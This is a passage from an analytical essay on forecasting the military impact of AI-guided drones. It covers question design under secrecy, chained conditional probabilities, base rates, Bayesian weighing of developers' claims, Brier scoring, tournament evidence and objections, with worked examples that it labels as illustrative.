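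Steckler's evidence is also a reason not to generalise too far from Iran. A total war against an equal, such as China, would lower most of the barriers, though not all of them, because political will would bring more research, shorter reviews and wider support for promising tools. The Iran war gave the Americans no comparable motive. Ukraine has had one since 2022, and small drones spread through its army within about three years. A forecaster who relied on Iran alone would probably underestimate how much AI could change a war in which the country using it was fighting to survive. But Steckler warns that a country that waits for such a war may not have time to develop the new factories, doctrine and training it needs.

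## How to turn this evidence into a forecast

A forecaster who has read the audits, trials and field reports still has to estimate a probability. Suppose a company has built a new terminal guidance kit for FPV drones, and a forecaster wants to know how likely the kit is to change the result of a campaign by the end of 2029. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, but the results from tournaments and forecasting websites are real.

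### Questions that secrecy cannot leave open

"Will AI transform warfare by 2030?" is hard to judge because it doesn't define "transform". A 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, which Open Philanthropy cites, has the same fault, because nobody had decided how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 needs no interpretation. Even an exactly worded prediction can still be hard to check if the data are missing. Researchers who checked a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 found figures for other years but none for 2000.

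Secrecy makes military questions even harder. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI system that screens forecasting questions to treat a question as bad if the event could definitely happen but the evidence might come out only after the deadline.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) avoided this problem because it was about an announcement. On a platform that advises the US government, forecasters estimated the chance that the military would admit, within the next four quarters, that a drone had selected and attacked a person without human intervention. Only a statement by someone with authority to speak on the matter could settle the question. The crowd's final forecast was 0% in the one-month scoring periods that closed in October and December 2021,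 and again in the period that closed in August 2022. An administrator voided the original question. The crowd was probably right to expect no announcement, but its forecasts don't show whether such a strike took place.

*Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, asked more directly about the event itself. Its 124 forecasters gave a probability of 38%, with a middle range of 25 to 64%. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved. There may never be a firm answer, because assassins have good reason to hide their methods.

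*Will western sources conclude, before 2025, that Israel has used white phosphorus* is a more useful model for a forecasting question. It would resolve as yes if any three sources on a fixed list, mostly governments and international bodies, concluded before 2025 that Israel had used it improperly, so nobody had to settle the facts. The weak point is the list, which includes Israel and the United States, but requiring three sources limits any one government's power to block an answer.

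A forecaster can split the vague question about 2030 into three questions, each about a single level. Each question resolves as "no" if nobody publishes the required evidence in time.

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Fielded in quantity | Will Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announce by 31 March 2029 that it bought at least 500,000 drones with terminal guidance in 2028? |
| Used in combat | Will at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC and the UN report by 31 December 2030, each from its own evidence, that a weapon attacked a person in 2027 or 2028 whom no operator had selected? |
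| Performs as claimed | Will somebody publish, by 31 December 2030, a test under jamming in which guided drones hit at least twice as often as unguided ones, with similar crews and at least 50 flights per group? |

The "no" rule guarantees an answer, but the forecaster is then predicting whether evidence of an attack will emerge, rather than whether an attack will happen. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a weapon attacks a person in this way in 2027 or 2028. Suppose also that a real attack would have a 50% chance of coming to light by the end of 2030, and that mistaken reports would have a 3% chance of appearing if no attack occurred. The combat question then has about a 22% chance of resolving as yes (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.03). A forecaster should write down both the 40% and the 22%, since only the 22% will be scored.

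The table has no question about the results of wars, because no observable event proves that AI moved a front. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a 50-kilometre advance twice, first assuming that most of an army's drones carry guidance and then that few do. But the difference between the two estimates is not the effect of the guidance, because an army that can equip most of its drones is probably richer and better organised, and might have advanced anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the same problem with examples from elections and the economy.

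### Multiplying along the levels

People who forecast AI in general also confuse levels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Language models drafted most of the review, and it contains no new data, but the review team checked it and the distinction is sound.

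The forecaster can go through the levels for the guidance kit in order. Each probability is conditional on everything above it in the table having happened.

| Level | Probability, given the levels above | Probability of reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| A working kit exists | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A force fields it in quantity | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| The force uses it in combat | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| It performs as claimed | 0.5 | 0.26 |
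| It changes the result of a campaign | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The answer is about 8%, which comes from multiplying the chance of each level given the levels above. A forecaster who instead multiplied the overall chances in the right-hand column would get about 0.5%, which is fourteen times too low.

Small errors also compound. If all five probabilities are a tenth too low, their product is about 41% too low. A forecaster who is slightly cautious at every step of a long chain therefore tends to end up with a final probability that is too low. Estimating that probability directly is a useful check.

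The chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as a kit that falls short of its developer's claims but still matters. If such a kit has a 10% chance of changing a campaign, that adds 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the total rises to about 10%.

### Choosing a comparison class

Each probability in the chain should start from a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before. It is hard to decide what counts as similar. A guidance kit, for example, is an AI system, a drone component, a small company's product and a wartime purchase, and each description suggests a different set of past cases.

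A reference class is more useful when its cases face the same limits as the outcome being forecast. Whether the kit reaches the field in quantity depends mostly on money, factories and urgency, so the right comparison is with other cheap equipment that armies have tried to buy quickly. Software such as Maven is a poor comparison, because adding a user to a program is far easier than building a drone.

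The forecaster then splits the class by urgency, into peacetime and wartime programmes. Replicator missed its deadline in peacetime, while FPV drones spread through Ukraine's army within a few years. Suppose 3 in 10 peacetime programmes and 7 in 10 wartime ones reach their intended quantity by the date given, and the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the buyer will be at war. The base rate is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6, the figure used in the chain.

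The other levels need different reference classes. For existence, Kott and Perconti's 76% for 20-year forecasts is too low, since the company already has a kit. For combat use, the class is equipment that armies at war buy in quantity, nearly all of which gets used. For performance, it is the audited claims of the 1990s. Five of the six shrank by more than a fifth, even under lenient checks. The last level has the least evidence, and the 0.3 is mostly judgement.

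An empty record doesn't justify a probability of zero. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If the American military had admitted to no autonomous strikes in ten years, the rule would give a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that it would admit to one the following year. That may be too high for a military that prefers to keep quiet, but the crowd's 0% was too low, because a leak, a new policy or a general who wanted credit could have prompted an admission.

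### Weighing a seller's claim

Suppose the developer claims that the kit at least doubles the share of flights that hit their targets. The forecaster should consider how likely the developer would be to make that claim if it were false.

The forecaster assigns a probability of 0.15 to a large gain (the claim is true), 0.45 to a modest gain (any smaller improvement) and 0.40 to no gain (the kit is no better than what the army already flies). A large gain gets the lowest probability partly because, in Jajcay's flight records, saving every flight lost to Russian jamming would have raised the success rate by only about 60%.

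The developer would almost certainly advertise a large gain if there were one, so that likelihood is 0.9. Some developers would describe a modest gain as large (0.6), and a few would claim a large gain when there was none (0.3). Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.135, 0.27 and 0.12, then divide each product by their total, 0.525, to get the new probabilities.

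| | Large gain | Modest gain | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the developer claims a large gain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After the claim | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Chance of an independent report of a large gain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| After the report | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The claim raises the probability of a large gain from 15% to 26%, but a modest gain is still twice as likely. The claim mainly lowers the probability of no gain.

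Now suppose that researchers with no stake in the company report a large gain from their own observations. Even if the kit is excellent, the chance of such a report is only 50%, because few independent researchers get near the front. But the report is stronger evidence than the developer's claim, because it would be ten times less likely if the kit were useless, and the claim would be only three times less likely. The report raises the probability of a large gain to 53%, so the chain uses 0.5 for performance. With the original 0.15, the chance that the kit changes a campaign would have been about 2% instead of 8%.

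A newspaper report that only repeats the developer's announcement should not change the forecast, because the newspaper would print the story whether or not the kit worked. A forecaster who reads the same claim in three places and counts it three times makes a serious mistake. The probabilities become 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, almost exactly what they would be with the developer's claim and a real independent report.

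The same applies to the 70 to 80% success rate for AI-guided drones in Ukraine. A forecaster who can't tell whether Bondar's interviewees had separate evidence should give their agreement little weight and try to find out, because the answer matters more than ten more articles with the same number.

### When nobody reports anything

Failing to find public evidence of a weapon is also evidence, though usually weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some army is already using a drone that chooses its own human targets, then searches for any public trace of it and finds none. Armies hide such things, so the chance of finding no trace might be 70% even if the drone is in use. If it isn't in use, the chance is 95%, with false rumours appearing the other 5% of the time. The forecaster's probability falls only to about 42%, which is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95).

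Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a drone test that may have gone unreported for two years. On 10 June 2026 a report surfaced that Ukrainian forces had tested a swarm of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones allegedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without any human input. If the report is true, a forecaster who took the lack of reports in 2025 as proof that no army had done this was wrong. Otherwise, it belongs among the 5% of rumours that are false. Nobody can count the cases that never surface, so the two-year delay can't be assumed to be typical.

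Finding no evidence of a system is much more informative if the system would be hard to hide. The same search might have a 5% chance of missing a program with 100,000 users, like Maven. If it found nothing, a 50% probability that such a program exists would fall to about 5%.

It is also a mistake to update again for every month of silence. An army that has kept a secret for a year will probably keep it for another month, so the thirteenth month of silence adds very little evidence. A forecaster who treated each month as a fresh search with the same 70% and 95% would go from 50% to under 3% in a year, despite learning almost nothing new.

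### Setting triggers and keeping score

Before more evidence arrives, the forecaster should write down what would change the estimate, and by how much. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that bad news was irrelevant. For the guidance kit, starting from the 53% chance of a large gain, the list might look like this:

| Event | Its chance if the gain is large / modest / none | Chance of a large gain afterwards |
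|---|---|---|
| The army reorders at least five times as many kits | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 64% |
| The army stops buying within a year | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.5 | 23% |
| A trial with matched crews finds a gain, but less than double | 0.05 / 0.7 / 0.2 | 8% |

The trial matters most because it measures the thing in question. An army may stop buying a good kit for reasons such as poor training, which is how Sakharchuk explained the collapse of interest in AI-guided drones in 2024. The second row has 0.05 instead of zero to allow for that possibility.

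Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan, but they warn against tying an automatic policy response to each trigger, because AI systems have passed many impressive thresholds without any single threshold changing policy much. That warning applies less to forecasts, which are easy to revise.

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy once the question resolves. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 8% scores 0.0064 if the event doesn't happen and 0.8464 if it does, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. An older version adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. There, a forecaster who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly scores 0.5 on a question with two answers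 and about 0.67 on one with three, according to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024).

Forecasters get the lowest (best) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% and writes 30% can expect a score of 0.21. Writing 10% to look decisive or 50% to look careful raises the expected score to 0.25.

On Metaculus, 15 forecasters put a 17% chance on *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* It resolved as no, for a Brier score of about 0.03, where 0 is perfect. A good score on one easy question is little evidence of skill. If 8% of some set of rare events happen, a forecaster who gives each one 8% will average 0.074, and one who carelessly writes 0% every time will average 0.080. Telling the two apart would take a great many questions.

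Another reason to forecast the lower levels is that those questions resolve sooner. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a record while the larger question is still open. For the guidance kit, a forecaster could have scores on delivery and test forecasts by 2028, well before anyone knows how the kit affects campaigns.

### Results from forecasting tournaments

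The best evidence for these habits comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment within these tournaments. Each year, participants could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to training that took less than an hour and covered comparison classes and base rates, updating in proportion to the strength of new evidence, averaging independent evidence, and common biases.

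Over four years, the trained groups had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the untrained ones. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19, a modest gain but worthwhile for an hour of training. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained groups were just more talented. However, Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the training worked, so the result supports the training as a whole more than any single step. They also belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which had developed the training.

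Scientific American reports that people who had the training revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also lists frequent updating among the predictors of accuracy, along with training, time spent deliberating and working in teams that discussed their reasons. Frequent updating may partly reflect how much somebody cares about a question, and people who care also read more.

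Averaging several people's forecasts also works well. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions from the same tournaments. It compared complicated statistical models with a weighted average that gave more influence to people with good records and frequent updates. Martin then moved this average away from 50%, so that 70% became about 78%. The adjusted average was more accurate than every model. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters each know something different, but it is riskier for military AI, where ten forecasters may all have read the same press release.

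Martin also writes that the winning team did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. One of the two sources for this claim is Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts. Even so, it is encouraging for outsiders that the team did so well by handling public evidence carefully.

The main limit is that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy, while the kit forecast looks three years ahead. An earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance on questions several years away, though less than people often assume. The tournament questions were also chosen to have clear answers, and questions about military AI seldom have them.

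AI programs can now do some of this work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A program can give a quick second opinion on each level of a chain, but each level is a conditional question. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The programs also read the same repeated claims as everybody else.

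### Objections

The likelihoods in the worked example are invented, so its precise-looking results are too, and the same is largely true in practice. But somebody who reads a developer's claim and feels "fairly convinced" has also judged how often such claims are false, without writing it down. Writing it down lets others change it and see how the forecast changes.

Suppose the developer is less honest than the forecaster thought and would claim a large gain from a useless kit 50% of the time instead of 30%. After the independent report, the probability of a large gain is 51% instead of 53%, so the guess about the developer's honesty hardly matters. Suppose instead that the independent researchers are easier to fool, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability then falls to 39%, so the forecaster's time is better spent investigating the researchers than the developer.

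More elaborate calculation doesn't guarantee more accuracy. In Martin's comparison, statistical models that learned their probabilities from hundreds of thousands of forecasts were less accurate than a weighted average. The evidence on military AI can probably support no more detail than three possibilities and a few round likelihoods.

Another objection is that every war is different, so base rates from Iraq or Kosovo can't describe the next one. This objection is strong at the highest level, campaign outcomes, because there are few campaigns to count and Biddle's work suggests that the same weapon has very different effects on skilled and unskilled armies. It is much weaker at lower levels, because factory output, budgets and sellers' exaggerations follow similar patterns from one war to the next.

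A forecaster can keep the two apart by giving the last figure as a range. If the chance that a successful kit changes a campaign is anywhere from 10% to 60%, the probability for the whole chain is 3% to 15%. That range is wide, but even its top is far below the 50% needed to claim that the kit is more likely than not to decide a campaign. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners prepare for plausible and serious scenarios without waiting for agreement on their probability, which is sensible for an army that might face the kit.

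The most serious objection is that the method is too cautious about AI. Forecasters have lately been too slow far more often than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
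| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records in tournaments like IARPA's, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. That forecast scores about 0.86, close to the worst possible score. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, such as the mathematics test MATH, between 2021 and 2023.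 Machine-learning researchers had corrected themselves by the second year, but superforecasters had not.

Todd's comparison also qualifies the usual rule of discounting claims by interested parties. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months typically took six to eighteen. Their claims about capability deserved more weight than outsiders gave them. But drone makers' claims deserve less trust, because a kill on a jammed battlefield is harder to check than a benchmark score.

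Forecasters' errors are less one-sided on questions other than AI capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. In 2018, 96 Metaculus users estimated how many of the top ten AI companies would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons (Anthony, 2018, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*). The community expected about six, and the answer four months later was two. This is only one question, but the users overestimated how fast institutions would act, whereas forecasters usually underestimate how fast AI capabilities will improve.

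Forecasters should therefore correct for past underestimation at the levels that depend on software. The correction is tiny for the guidance kit, because the kit already exists. Raising 0.95 to 0.99 leaves the answer at about 8%. The correction could be large for a system that needs a capability nobody has yet demonstrated. If a cautious forecaster gives such a system a 30% chance of existing by 2029 and recent experience justifies 60%, every later product in the chain doubles. The correction should also apply to the performance figure where better software would fix a weakness, such as difficulty recognising vehicles in snow, but not to the number of drones a factory can build.
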